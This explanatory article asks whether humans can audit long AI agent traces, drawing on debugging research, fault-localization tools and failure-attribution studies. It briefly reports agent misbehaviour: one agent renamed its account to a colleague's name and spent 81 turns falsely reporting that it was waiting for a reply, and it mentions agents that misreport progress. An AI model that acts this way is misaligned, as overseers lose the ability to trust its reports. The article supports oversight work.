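# Can humans find failures by auditing long AI agent execution traces?

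## What is an agent trace, and what does it mean to audit one?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop, with access to tools such as a web browser, a command line or a company's database. The model reads the task, writes a message or requests a tool call, receives the result, and repeats these steps until it stops or hits a limit. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles what the model reads at each turn, runs the tools and ends the run. Some systems use several agents, often with an orchestrator that assigns work to agents that browse, read files or write code.

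A trace is the ordered record of one agent run. Anthropic includes outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results in the trace, which it also calls a "transcript" or "trajectory". Each entry is a step, usually one agent message or one tool call with its result. The trace does not contain the final state of the world. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends its trace by announcing that the flight is booked, but someone would have to check the booking database to know whether a reservation exists.

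Traces can be long. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body, reports in *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* that its tests produce thousands of them, each equivalent to dozens of pages of text. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of 201 recorded events in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. It renamed its own administrator account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

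Auditing a trace means reading some or all of it to judge whether the run went wrong, where and why. Users do this when a result looks wrong, developers do it to decide what to change, and evaluators do it because a success rate does not show why an agent failed. The AI Security Institute checks traces for bugs and refusals that hide what a model can do, and for agents that misreport their progress. NIST, the US standards agency, worked with the institute on a paper about building tools for such audits. Outside assessors may also need traces. Amendments to the EU AI Act published in July 2026 let the EU's AI Office appoint independent auditors and order the companies it supervises to retain data and documents, which could well include traces.

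Article 14 of the same Act, as amended, requires providers to build each high-risk AI system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, spot anomalies, resist over-relying on its output, interpret that output correctly, override it and stop the system. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rule applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI inside the regulated products covered by Annex I.

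### An invented trace

The trace below is invented. A company asks an agent how much it spent on travel from April to June. The correct answer is €48,000.

| Step | What the agent does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plans to find the monthly expense files and add up the travel costs | Nothing |
| 2 | Lists the finance folder | Files for April, May, June and "June corrected", plus a notes file |
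| 3 | Opens the April, May and June files | Three expense tables |
| 4 | Runs a script that adds up the column "travel" | An error message: no such column |
| 5 | Changes the name to "Travel" and runs the script again | €14,000, €16,500 and €11,500 |
| 6 | Opens the notes file to check the currency | "All amounts in euros. June was resubmitted, use the corrected file." |
| 7 | Adds up the three monthly figures again as a check | €42,000 |
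| 8 | Answers €42,000 and adds that it has checked the total | The run ends |

The failure is the wrong figure in step 8, since that is what the company would notice if it noticed anything. The fault is the choice of the outdated June file in step 3. The wrong June figure that the agent carries from step to step in between is an error, the term Wang and colleagues take from dependable computing for a wrong state. Step 3 is also the decisive step, the earliest one whose mistake caused the run to fail.

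Only step 4 looks bad, and it did no harm. Step 7 looks reassuring, but it checks only the arithmetic, not the input. This is a silent failure, meaning that no error message or failed test marks the wrong answer.

Real failures often follow this pattern. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In the runs where they could measure the fault's position, it first appeared a median of 18% of the way through. In 72% of all the failed runs, the trace contained something that contradicted the mistake before the failure, like the note in step 6, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. These percentages are rough because nobody has yet checked a sample of the annotations against independent human ones.

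The early fault can also be much harder to notice than its consequences. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call this downstream contamination. In one of their examples, a wrong click at step 12 takes the browser to an irrelevant page, and the agent spends its later steps trying to recover and going wrong again. A reviewer scanning for trouble will probably stop at one of those recovery attempts rather than at the wrong click.

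### Detection, localization and explanation

Auditing covers three tasks, and they need different evidence.

Detection means deciding whether the run failed. The best evidence is usually outside the trace, in a known correct answer or the state of the database. Someone who knows that the company spent €48,000 can detect the failure from step 8 alone, but someone with only the trace must notice that the folder holds two June files or that the agent ignored the note. The trace may be the best evidence of a forbidden action, because an agent can break a rule and still reach a correct answer.

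Localization means finding the fault in a run that is known to have failed. The reviewer has to see the individual steps, understand which later steps depend on which earlier ones, and have some idea of what a correct step would have been. The reviewer may also have to check sources outside the log. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs in which three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step. When an agent had browsed the web, the experts had to visit the same sites to see whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it.

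Explaining a fault means saying why it happened, in enough detail to prevent the next one. The agent in the example may have had instructions to open files whose names matched the month exactly, or the harness may have cut off the folder listing before the model saw it. To tell which, a reviewer needs the agent's instructions and the exact text the model received, but a trace may include neither.

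Wang and colleagues searched the raw Who&When logs and found that in 26 of the 58 runs from one system, Magentic-One, the model provider's content filter had crashed the orchestrator. In 25 of these, the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of those 25 runs. Those agents may well have made real mistakes earlier, but a developer who relied only on the labels would not learn about the crash.

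A reviewer who knows that a run failed has the easier job. There is something to find, so it makes sense to keep reading until it turns up. Without that knowledge, a reviewer who has found nothing cannot tell a good run from a well-hidden fault, and has to decide when to stop. Knowing the correct answer helps further: in the travel example the total is €6,000 short, which suggests checking for a month that is €6,000 short. (Automatic judges can benefit as well, though in Zhang and colleagues' tests the correct answer did not help in every setting.)

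Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues point out that many agent systems have an automatic check that shows whether a task failed, but finding the responsible step still takes a lot of work. This is true of benchmarks, but in everyday use there is often no such check. An experiment that gives people only failed traces therefore tests whether they can find the responsible step, and provides little evidence about whether they would have suspected those runs had failed.

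### The decisive step, formally

Zhang and colleagues define the decisive step by a counterfactual. Write τ for the run, and let Z(τ) = 1 if it fails and Z(τ) = 0 if it succeeds. Suppose agent *i* makes a mistake at step *t*. Replace that action with a correct one, keep everything before it, and adjust the later actions "accordingly to ensure correctness". Call the modified run τ′. Then

Δ(*i*, *t*) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0, and Δ(*i*, *t*) = 0 otherwise.

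A mistake with Δ = 1 is decisive: fixing it turns failure into success. Several mistakes in one run can pass this test, so the definition picks the earliest:

(*i*\*, *t*\*) = the pair with the smallest *t* among all pairs with Δ(*i*, *t*) = 1.

In the travel example, opening the corrected file in step 3 gives €48,000, and so does acting on the note in step 6. Both steps pass, and step 3 is chosen because it comes first.

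This definition depends on how we treat the later actions. If we correct the misspelt column name in step 4 and make every later action correct too, the agent heeds the note in step 6 and the run succeeds. Read literally, the definition therefore makes step 4 decisive as well, although the misspelling had nothing to do with the wrong total. Step 3 still gets the blame here because it comes earlier. In a run where the harmless slip came first, it would be blamed for the failure.

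The obvious fix is to change one step and let the agent continue as it otherwise would. *CausalFlow* (2026) does this by replacing a step, rerunning the ones after it and checking whether the task now succeeds. This solves the problem with step 4, but it causes another when a run contains several independent faults. Suppose the script had also left out all train tickets. Correcting only the June file would still give a wrong total, and so would correcting only the script, so the run would have no decisive step. Wang and colleagues recorded a second, causally independent fault in 26 of their 95 runs, plus 8 more in which the second event was a harness fault. The Who&When labels rest on expert judgement (*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026), not on reruns.

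Repaired mistakes cause trouble in practice too. *When to Intervene?* (2026) describes a web agent that selects the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, types "SEA" into it, notices the mistake one step later, and returns to the airline's site to resume the search. If the run later fails for another reason, the slip should not count as the origin of the failure, unless the detour used up steps the agent needed. Human labellers sometimes blame repaired mistakes anyway. Wang and colleagues compared their results with the human labels on 88 Who&When runs and placed the origin of the failure later than the label did in 11 of them. In most of those 11, the labelled step was a real mistake that the agents had later repaired.

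Omissions are even harder to assign to a step. The plan in step 1 did not include a check for outdated files. If it had, the run would have succeeded, so one could blame step 1 instead of step 3. But by that reasoning, one could blame almost any failure on a plan that didn't rule it out. *DeFA* (2026) sensibly considers whether a correct alternative was feasible at that point. In step 1 the agent had not yet seen the folder, which favors step 3 as the origin. For systems with several agents, *EDGE* (2026) treats withheld information as a mistake in the step that should have passed it on, and repairs that step by adding the information. This works if everybody agrees which step that was. In 37 of the 88 runs, Wang and colleagues put the origin earlier than the human label did, usually because a plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption.

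Analysts can also disagree about what the agents should have done. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes two analysts reading the same failed run. One expects the agents to search the web first and the other accepts starting with code, so they blame different steps, though neither has misread the run. The paper concludes that a failed run can have several valid decisive steps, and the three experts hired for the study often marked different ones. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) likewise labels a set of contributing steps, including every pointless repetition of a query that has already failed.

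A single label makes scoring easy, and most published numbers depend on one. But a reviewer who names step 6 in the travel example has understood the failure and would still get no credit.

### How to measure an audit

Measuring how well a reviewer detects failures takes two numbers. The detection rate is the share of failed runs that the reviewer flags as failed, and the false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs that the reviewer flags by mistake. If 20 of 100 runs failed, and a reviewer flags 15 of those along with 8 of the 80 successful runs, the detection rate is 75% and the false-alarm rate is 10%. The reviewer's flags are less useful when failures are rare. If only 10 runs in 1,000 fail, the same reviewer will catch seven or eight of them and raise 99 false alarms.

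Studies usually measure localization by step accuracy, which *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the probability that the named step is the labelled one. Agent accuracy measures only whether the named agent is right, which is easier because one agent may act many times in a run. Some studies also accept a step within a fixed distance of the label. Trace length matters when comparing scores. In Zhang and colleagues' data, random guessing has a step accuracy of 19% on the short runs and about 4% on the long ones.

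Time per trace is how long a person spends before giving a verdict, and it should include any checking outside the log. The experts who labelled Magentic-One runs for In and colleagues spent about half an hour per trace.

The last measure is agreement between reviewers, which matters because the labels themselves come from people. Raw agreement flatters them, since two people who call nearly every run fine will agree most of the time whatever they have read. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

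κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement one would expect by chance. Say two reviewers judge the same 100 runs. Both call 15 failed and 65 fine, and they split on the other 20, ten each way. They agree on 80%. Each of them calls a quarter of the runs failed, so two people guessing independently at that rate would agree on 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 62.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or about 0.47, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to larger groups of reviewers and to incomplete sets of labels. Neither statistic measures whether the reviewers are right: two people who both trust the closing message in step 8 agree with each other, and both miss the failure.

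## How do programmers find faults in code, logs and traces?

Debugging, which researchers have studied for more than four decades, is the closest well-studied task to reading an agent trace. In both tasks, someone starts from a bad result and looks for the mistake that caused it. In most debugging studies, participants knew from the start that the program failed, so the results apply to locating faults and hardly at all to detecting failures.

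### How the search goes

In *A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice*, Li and Coblenz (2026) watched seven professional developers debug their own projects and studied recordings of five more who livestream their programming. The developers worked on 17 debugging tasks, which took about 11 hours. One developer spent 18 minutes on a problem with resetting a pop-up window, while another spent almost two and a half hours on a deadlock in an operating system kernel.

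The developers reproduced the failure, built a mental model of the code involved, wrote a fix and checked it. Building the mental model took most of the effort, and they learned just enough about the system to fix the bug. Li and Coblenz mostly heard developers start with a vague hunch that something in one area was off and refine it while reading, whereas textbook accounts describe programmers forming and testing hypotheses. One developer paused the program inside a function, decided that this function was the one that mattered, skimmed the names in it, admitted to not understanding it and asked an AI to explain it. The sample was small, the developers were thinking aloud in front of an observer or an audience, and the researchers left out livestreams in which AI did most of the debugging.

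*Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?* (Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which 12 practitioners diagnosed 27 real bugs. The researchers collected 476 descriptions of how the participants did this. Some worked backwards from the wrong output to its origin. Others followed the execution forwards, or read the code until they understood it. Some changed the input until the program worked, then compared the good run with the bad one.

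The choice depended on the symptom. For crashes, 55 of 137 descriptions involved working backwards, which makes sense because a crash marks a place to start. For wrong results, 112 of 270 involved working forwards. The line that prints a wrong number may be far from the line that computed it, so it can be easier to start where everything is still right. The travel total in the invented trace is a failure of this kind, which is a reason to read that trace from the top rather than from the answer.

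### Twelve practitioners and 27 bugs

The same experiment, which produced a benchmark named DBGBench, is the best available measure of how well practitioners find faults. Eleven professional engineers and one researcher worked on bugs from find and grep, two widely used command-line programs with 17,000 and 19,000 lines of code. For each bug, they received a short report, the code and a failing test, and had to point out the faulty code, explain the failure and write a patch.

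One of the bugs made a search for files less than two days old return files exactly two days old instead. The program calls the same function twice to read the option "-2". The first call moves past the minus sign, so the second call reads only "2" and interprets it as "exactly two". Nothing crashes, and the second call handles its input correctly.

Participants reported spending an average of 32 minutes diagnosing a bug and 16 minutes patching it. The hardest diagnosis took about 55 minutes. Four bugs stood out as very difficult, though three of these needed only a one-line change. In one of them, the program crashed far from the code that had corrupted its memory.

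The participants agreed surprisingly often. For most bugs, more than 75% of the participants independently named the same location as part of the explanation, and on average about ten of the twelve gave essentially the same diagnosis. A typical diagnosis mentioned ten statements spread over three or four places. Those who disagreed with the majority were less confident, at 2.4 on a five-point scale against 3.7 for those who agreed. By contrast, the three experts whom In and colleagues hired often blamed different steps for the same failed agent run. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Böhme and colleagues asked for three to five regions of code per bug, which leaves more room for overlap than asking for a single decisive step.

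Even when programmers agreed on the diagnosis, they often wrote faulty patches. Of 290 patches, 282 passed the test that had previously failed, but only 182 (63%) also passed a code review by the researchers. Of the 108 faulty patches, 60 broke something that had worked before, 22 fixed only part of the bug, and 19 treated the symptom. One such patch for the file-search bug fixed searches for files younger than a given age but not searches for older files.

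These figures probably overstate the average programmer's ability. The researchers invited 89 engineers, and only 12 finished the two to three days of work. In a pilot, five students who rated their own skills as advanced or expert produced five patches in total in a day.

### Debuggers, print statements and logs

A debugger lets a programmer pause a running program at a chosen line, inspect its variables and continue one line at a time. *On the Dichotomy of Debugging Behavior Among Programmers* (Beller, Spruit and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 176 developers and separately recorded what 458 developers did in two popular programming environments. In the survey, 81.3% said they used the built-in debugger, but only 28.8% of the recorded developers started it.

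The real gap is probably smaller, because the two groups were different people, the survey probably attracted developers with an interest in debugging, and the median participant in the recordings contributed only six days. Everyone in the most active tenth used the debugger. But the developers who used it spent less than 14% of their active time in it, and about half of their debugging sessions lasted 40 seconds or less.

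In the survey, 71.6% of respondents used print statements to debug. This means adding a line that prints a variable's value, running the program again and reading the output. Respondents liked that this works almost anywhere and needs no setup, though some called it inefficient. The survey also found that 72.2% of respondents examined log files, which contain messages that a program writes as it runs.

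A programmer who adds a print statement has already seen the failure and can choose what to record, while whoever wrote the logging code had to guess in advance what would be useful. An agent trace is a log in this respect. If the harness did not save the exact text that the model received at step 3, a reviewer cannot add it later.

In three quarters of the recorded debugging sessions, the developer visited at most 5% of the project's classes (the units that make up a Java program). Finding a fault therefore depends heavily on how developers decide where to look.

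### Information foraging

Information foraging theory treats the choice of where to look next like an animal's search for food. *How Programmers Debug, Revisited* (Lawrance, Bogart and colleagues, 2013) applies the theory to debugging. The programmer is the predator, and the prey is the information needed to fix the bug. Code and documents form patches that may contain prey, and links connect the patches. Words near a link act as cues, and their scent is the programmer's estimate of how likely the link is to lead somewhere useful.

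The researchers turned this into a program that predicts where programmers will go next. It approximates scent by comparing the words of the bug report with the words around each link. Each word *i* in a text *d* gets a weight

*w*(*i*, *d*) = *f*(*i*, *d*) × log(*N* / *n*ᵢ),

where *f* is the word's frequency in that text relative to the text's most frequent word, *N* is the number of texts and *n*ᵢ is the number that contain the word. A rare word therefore counts for more than one that turns up everywhere. The scent of a text *d* for a bug report *q* is the cosine similarity of their weights:

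scent(*d*, *q*) = Σ *w*(*i*, *d*) *w*(*i*, *q*) / (√Σ *w*(*i*, *d*)² × √Σ *w*(*i*, *q*)²).

This score is 0 if they share no words, and 1 if they use the same words in the same weighted proportions. The model then spreads the scores along the links, so a low-scoring method linked to a high-scoring one also gains some scent.

Lawrance and colleagues tested the theory on ten professional programmers debugging a real open-source program. The programmers' spoken comments concerned scent far more often than hypotheses, and the model predicted their movements better than comparable models without scent. *The whats and hows of programmers' foraging diets* found that nine professional developers spent half of their time foraging. This fits the vague hunches that Li and Coblenz heard, because someone following cues doesn't need a hypothesis precise enough to test.

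The theory predicts where people look, but not whether they are right to look there. In the travel trace, the strongest scent comes from the harmless error message in step 4, so a reviewer who follows it will start in the wrong place.

### Program slicing

Program slicing identifies the statements that could have affected a value. *Program Slicing* (Weiser, 1981) defined a slice as a smaller program, made by deleting statements from the original, that still produces the same values for chosen variables at a chosen line. If one of those values is wrong and the fault isn't a missing statement, the faulty statement must be in the slice, and the programmer can ignore the rest of the program.

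The program below is invented. It should print 800 for travel but prints 500, because the limit in line 5 should be 0.

| Line | Code | In the slice on "travel" at line 8? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | trains = 300 | Yes |
| 2 | hotels = 500 | Yes |
| 3 | meals = 200 | No |
| 4 | travel = hotels | Yes |
| 5 | if trains > 400, run line 6 | Yes |
| 6 | travel = hotels + trains | Yes |
| 7 | food = meals × 2 | No |
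| 8 | print travel and food | Starting point |

To compute a slice, start at the chosen line and go backwards, keeping a set *A* of the variables that matter. Write DEF for the variables that a line changes and REF for those it reads. If a line changes something in *A*, it belongs in the slice, and the set just before that line becomes

(*A* − DEF) ∪ REF.

Otherwise *A* stays as it is. Line 7 changes only "food", so the slicer drops it. Line 6 changes "travel", so the slicer keeps it, and now "hotels" and "trains" matter. Line 5 changes no variables, but it decides whether line 6 runs, so the slicer adds it along with the variable it reads. The slicer repeats this process until it finds nothing new to add. Weiser showed that no algorithm can always find the smallest possible slice, so practical slicers keep extra lines rather than risk dropping ones that matter.

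Weiser suspected that experienced programmers already slice programs in their heads, and tested the idea on 21 of them. Each debugged three programs of 75 to 150 lines, and they found the bug in 59 of 63 attempts. Weiser then showed them fragments of about ten statements, with all the variable names changed, and asked whether each had appeared in the programs. Some fragments were blocks of neighbouring lines, and others were made up of scattered lines. One of the scattered fragments was the slice that led to the bug.

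The programmers recognized the relevant slice in almost half of the 63 cases. They did not recognize the neighbouring lines significantly more often, and they did much worse with an irrelevant slice or a fragment made of every third or fourth statement. The lines of the relevant slice were not grouped on the page, so the programmers had probably connected them mentally while debugging. This evidence is indirect, because they may have remembered those lines simply from looking at them for longer, and nobody in the experiment was given a slicing tool.

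The results with actual tools are mixed. *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (Parnin and Orso, 2011) reviews the early experiments. Weiser and a colleague found no benefit from an interactive slicer on a 100-line program. When they switched to a 25-line program, a paper printout and a narrower kind of slice that also used passing tests, programmers found some of the bugs faster. In another experiment, three students with a slicing tool did no better than three without it on programs of about 400 lines. On programs of 25 to 52 lines, the tool saved time, but only for some of them. Discouragingly, the benefits appeared in the smallest programs, where people need help least.

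One problem is that slices can be large. In Weiser's tests, slices of a 380-line program averaged 100 lines, and almost every slice of a 15-line matrix multiplication routine contained the entire routine. Dynamic slicing produces smaller slices by considering only what happened in one run, but it can leave out the fault. In the invented program, line 6 never ran, so a simple dynamic slice would keep lines 2 and 4 and omit the faulty condition in line 5. *Combining Dynamic Slicing and Spectrum-Based Fault Localization* still describes the practical use of slicing as limited.

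An experiment in *Revisiting Program Slicing with Ownership-Based Information Flow* (Crichton, 2022) shows where slices help. Crichton built an editor extension that fades out all code unrelated to what the programmer has selected. Eighteen developers each debugged three small programs, two with the extension and one without.

| Task | The fault | What happened with the extension |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting up a web address | The code removes the last part of the path and never puts it back | Developers were faster, and suspected the right code 3.5 minutes earlier on average |
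| Computing a median | The code divides by the length of the wrong list | No clear benefit |
| Reading command-line options | An error message uses an outdated copy of the data | Developers skipped some irrelevant code, but only 2 of 12 found the fault, against 1 of 6 without the extension |

In the first task, the extension highlighted a line that developers had not thought to check. In the second, the clue was a missing highlight on a list that should have affected the result, and hardly anyone noticed it. One participant explained afterwards that the missing highlight didn't register.

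The travel trace has the same problem. A slice on the figure of 42,000 would include the outdated June file. The agent ignored the instruction to use the corrected file, so that instruction had no effect on the sum and the slice would leave it out, even though it reveals the fault.

### Asking why

The Whyline builds on slicing, but lets programmers ask questions about a program's output instead of working with slices directly. Ko and Myers (2009) observe in *Finding Causes of Program Output with the Java Whyline* that a debugger requires programmers to guess which code to inspect, and that they usually guess wrong. The Whyline lets programmers start from the output instead. It records a run of the program, and the programmer moves a slider to the moment when something went wrong, clicks on the wrong output and picks a question from a menu.

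In one example, a user of a painting program draws a line and gets the wrong colour. When the programmer clicks on the line and asks why it has that colour, the Whyline shows the chain of events that produced it, next to the matching code. A follow-up question about the colour value leads to the code that mixes red, green and blue, which reads the green slider where it should read the blue one. In an earlier study without the tool, people took a median of 10 minutes to find this bug, mostly by searching the code for the word "color".

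For "why did" questions, the tool works backwards from the selected moment. For "why didn't" questions, it looks at what happened after that moment and searches for code that would have produced the missing output. It then shows which condition kept that code from running.

Ko and Myers tested the Whyline on 20 master's students with a median of a year and a half of industry experience. Half used the Whyline, and the other half used a conventional debugger that looked the same. Each student had up to 30 minutes for each of two real bugs in ArgoUML, a design program with 150,000 lines of code.

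The first task was to find the code behind an unwanted checkbox. All ten Whyline users succeeded, compared with only three people in the control group, and they were about twice as fast. The control group relied on text searches, with a median of seven each, but searching for the checkbox's label didn't lead to the right code because the program keeps its labels in a compressed file. In the second task, a list left out one of two classes with the same name. Four of the ten Whyline users succeeded and nobody in the control group did. Most people in both groups ran out of time, so there was no difference in speed, and the claim that the Whyline doubles speed is based only on the first task.

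Even when users reached the faulty method in the second task, they took considerable time to understand what was wrong. Ko and Myers attribute this to the tool having no information about what the program is supposed to do. Users also rarely used the "why didn't" questions, which could take up to a minute to answer. In slides on the tool, Ko adds that the approach is infeasible for long executions and that recording can change how real-time software behaves.

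### Comparing recorded runs

Programmers can also use a recording to compare a failed run with a successful one. Parnin and Orso describe a small experiment in which six people debugged two medium-sized programs, some with a display of the code that ran in one execution and not in the other. The results were inconclusive but gave some evidence that novices with the display could do better than experts without it. Other researchers automate the comparison over many tests to produce ranked lists of suspicious code. *Locating Faults with Program Slicing* (2021) compared such rankings with following dependencies, using 457 bugs and no users. For programs with a single fault, following dependencies was eight percentage points more effective than the best ranking formula.

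Faults are harder to find in large online services, because one click by a customer may trigger work in dozens of separate programs, each with its own log. Engineers use distributed tracing to connect these records. Every request carries an identifier, and each program records when it started and finished its part and which program called it. These records form a tree of calls, which an engineer can follow from a failed payment to the call that timed out without reading everything in between. The tree doesn't show whether an answer was right, so a service that promptly returns an outdated price appears to be working normally.

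Agent traces often have the same structure, which a reviewer can use to find a crashed tool or an agent that took far too long. The structure doesn't help with the June file, because that file opened without trouble.

### What changes when the program is an agent

Agent traces should be easier to read than program executions in some ways. A program may execute millions of operations in a second, which is why the Whyline works poorly on long runs. An agent's run has at most hundreds or thousands of steps, the harness has usually recorded them already, and many are in plain English.

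The biggest loss in moving from ordinary code to agents is that a failure may not repeat. Every bug in DBGBench came with a test that failed each time, and the developers whom Li and Coblenz watched began by reproducing the failure. An agent may take a different route on the next run, because the model's output is partly random and because websites and files change. This makes it less reliable to change the input and see what happens. Suppose an agent fails at a task half the time. If a developer rewrites one instruction and the next run succeeds, the rewrite may not be the reason, because half the runs succeeded before it. Five successes in a row would have a probability of about 3% if the rewrite made no difference, so the developer needs several runs to learn what a programmer learns from one. Tools that replay the recorded steps up to a chosen point can remove the randomness before that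 point, but not after it.

Dependencies are also harder to follow in an agent's trace. A slicer can drop line 7 of the invented program because "food" cannot affect "travel". But a language model reads its instructions and the earlier messages before it writes the next one, and any of that text could have influenced the result. Strictly speaking, the slice on an agent's answer is then everything the model had read, like Weiser's slices of the matrix routine. A reviewer can still trace a number or a file name back through the steps, as with the June figure. This catches copied values but may miss an instruction that changed how the agent approached the task.

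The prose in an agent's trace may not match what the agent did. An agent can write that it will use the corrected file and then open the old one, so the reviewer has to compare each stated intention with the tool call that follows. Ordinary code has no equivalent problem, except perhaps misleading comments, because a computer executes each line as written and a programmer who understands the line knows what it did.

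The programmers in these experiments knew what the right output was, because their bug reports described it and, in DBGBench, a test checked for it. Even so, more than a third of the patches were wrong, mostly because they broke behaviour that the test did not cover. People who ask an agent for a market analysis or a travel plan often write down much less about what they want. The reviewer must then decide what a good run would have looked like before looking for where this one went wrong.

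## Did automated fault localization help the programmers who used it?

Programmers who follow cues through unfamiliar code often start in the wrong place. Automated fault localization gives them a list of suspicious code to start from. Researchers have published hundreds of papers on such lists but have rarely tested them with people, and the few such experiments have produced mixed results on whether the lists help.

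### How the ranking works

The best-known method is spectrum-based fault localization, which ranks lines of code by how much more often failing tests run them than passing tests do. A spectrum is a record of which parts of a program ran. *Revisiting the Practical Use of Automated Software Fault Localization Techniques* (Ang, Perez and colleagues, 2017) traces the term to researchers working on the year 2000 problem, who compared runs of a program to find the parts that probably depended on the date.

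The tool runs every test and records which lines each one executes. It then scores each line and sorts the lines by score. The invented program below computes the cost of a trip. Line 3 is faulty because it adds the price of one hotel night however long the stay was. Tests A and B involve no hotel, C involves one night, D three nights, and E two nights paid in dollars.

| Line | Code | A | B | C | D | E | Tarantula | Ochiai |
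|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | total = fare | • | • | • | • | • | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 2 | if nights > 0, run line 3 | • | • | • | • | • | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 3 | total = total + hotel | | | • | • | • | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 4 | if paid in dollars, run line 5 | • | • | • | • | • | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 5 | total = total × exchange rate | | | | | • | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 6 | print total | • | • | • | • | • | 0.50 | 0.63 |
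| | Result | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | | |

Tarantula and Ochiai are two common scoring formulas. Write *f* for the number of failing tests that run the line and *F* for the number of all failing tests, and likewise *p* and *P* for the passing tests. Then

Tarantula = (*f* / *F*) / (*f* / *F* + *p* / *P*),

Ochiai = *f* / √(*F* × (*f* + *p*)).

The two failing tests and one of the three passing tests run line 3, so its Tarantula score is 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.75 and its Ochiai score is 2 / √(2 × 3) = 0.82. Only test E runs line 5, so its Tarantula score is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0) = 1 and its Ochiai score is 1 / √(2 × 1) = 0.71.

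Tarantula ranks the harmless line 5 first because no passing test runs it, even though line 5 can't have caused test D to fail. Ochiai lowers the score of a line that some failing tests don't run, so it ranks the faulty line first. With only one failing test, the two formulas always produce the same order.

Neither formula depends on what the code means. If the fault were in the condition in line 2, that line would tie with every other line that runs in all five tests. The method also needs failing tests, and somebody has to know which results are wrong. *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?* (Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun, 2024) cites an industrial study in which 90% of defects had no test that exposed them until a person had fixed them.

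### The first experiment with programmers

Parnin and Orso were the first to test such a ranking on people. They recruited graduate students from software engineering courses at Georgia Tech, 24 for the main experiment and 10 for a follow-up. The students' experience ranged from little programming outside their studies to years of work in industry.

Each student had up to 30 minutes for each of two bugs. One was in a 2,403-line version of Tetris, where square blocks rose when the player rotated them. The other was in NanoXML, a 4,408-line library that reads XML files, which reported mismatched tags in a file whose tags matched. The students worked in an ordinary programming environment with an added list of lines ranked by Tarantula. Clicking on an entry opened that line in the code. The faulty line was 7th in the list for Tetris and 83rd for NanoXML.

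In the main experiment, one group had the list for Tetris and the other for NanoXML. In the follow-up, everyone had the list for both tasks, but for half of the programmers, the researchers moved the faulty Tetris line down to 35th place and the faulty NanoXML line up to 16th. The table shows average times in minutes and seconds.

| Comparison | Tetris | NanoXML |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment: with the list, without it | 12:42, 14:14 | 20:16, 22:30 |
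| The ten students who finished both tasks: with the list, without it | 8:51, 14:28 | 20:16, 22:30 |
| Follow-up: original position, changed position | 10:12 (7th), 12:36 (35th) | 15:12 (83rd), 18:30 (16th) |

Only the difference between 8:51 and 14:28 was statistically significant, so the list helped only the stronger programmers on the easier task. That result is fragile because the researchers chose those ten students based on their performance. However, an earlier trial with 34 other students also found a significant benefit on Tetris.

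Moving the faulty line had no significant effect. The students who had it in 16th place for NanoXML were slightly slower than those who had it in 83rd. But with five people in each group, the study could have detected only a very large effect. The change to the Tetris list was also weaker than it looks, because another line from the faulty function moved up from 8th to 3rd place, and four of the five students used it to get to the right part of the code.

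Another difference between the two bugs was that NanoXML crashed with a stack trace, a list of the function calls that led to the error, so students without the ranking already had somewhere to start. Tetris gave them no such clue. Parnin and Orso suggest that this may explain why the ranking helped only with Tetris. If so, rankings may be most useful for failures that don't produce an error message.

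The list may also have improved the fixes. Several students without the list stopped the square from rising by changing the code that rotates blocks, and left the square's faulty setting unchanged. Nobody who used the list to fix the fault did this.

### Seeing the fault and recognizing it

Researchers usually evaluate a ranking by counting how many lines a programmer would have to read before reaching the faulty one. This assumes that programmers read the list from the top and recognize the fault when they see it.

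The students did neither. They jumped more than one place in 37% of their moves through the list, and they changed direction about ten times on average. Many were looking for lines that matched a suspicion they already had. Those who went through the list in order were mostly the weakest students, who finished neither task.

Ten students in the main experiment clicked on the faulty line, according to the researchers' logs. One then stopped using the tool, and the other nine kept using it for another ten minutes on average. This doesn't prove that they had missed the fault, because some may have understood it and wanted to check. *Human Attention During Localization* (2025), an eye-tracking study, gives more direct evidence that people can look at a fault without recognizing it. It reports that people who failed to find bugs in C programs had looked at the buggy line, while those who succeeded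 came back to it or spent longer on it.

A pointer to step 3 of the invented travel trace would probably have the same problem, because opening the June file looks sensible until the reviewer connects it with the folder listing or the note.

The counting method relies on other assumptions. *Evaluating the Impact of Experimental Assumptions in Automated Fault Localization* (2023) examines three: that the place where developers fixed a bug is its root cause, that the cause lies in a single statement, and that the number of statements a developer reads before reaching it measures effort. It found that 55% of the experiments in the papers it surveyed relied on at least one of them. Benchmarks that label one decisive step in each agent run make a similar assumption, that each failure can be traced to a single step.

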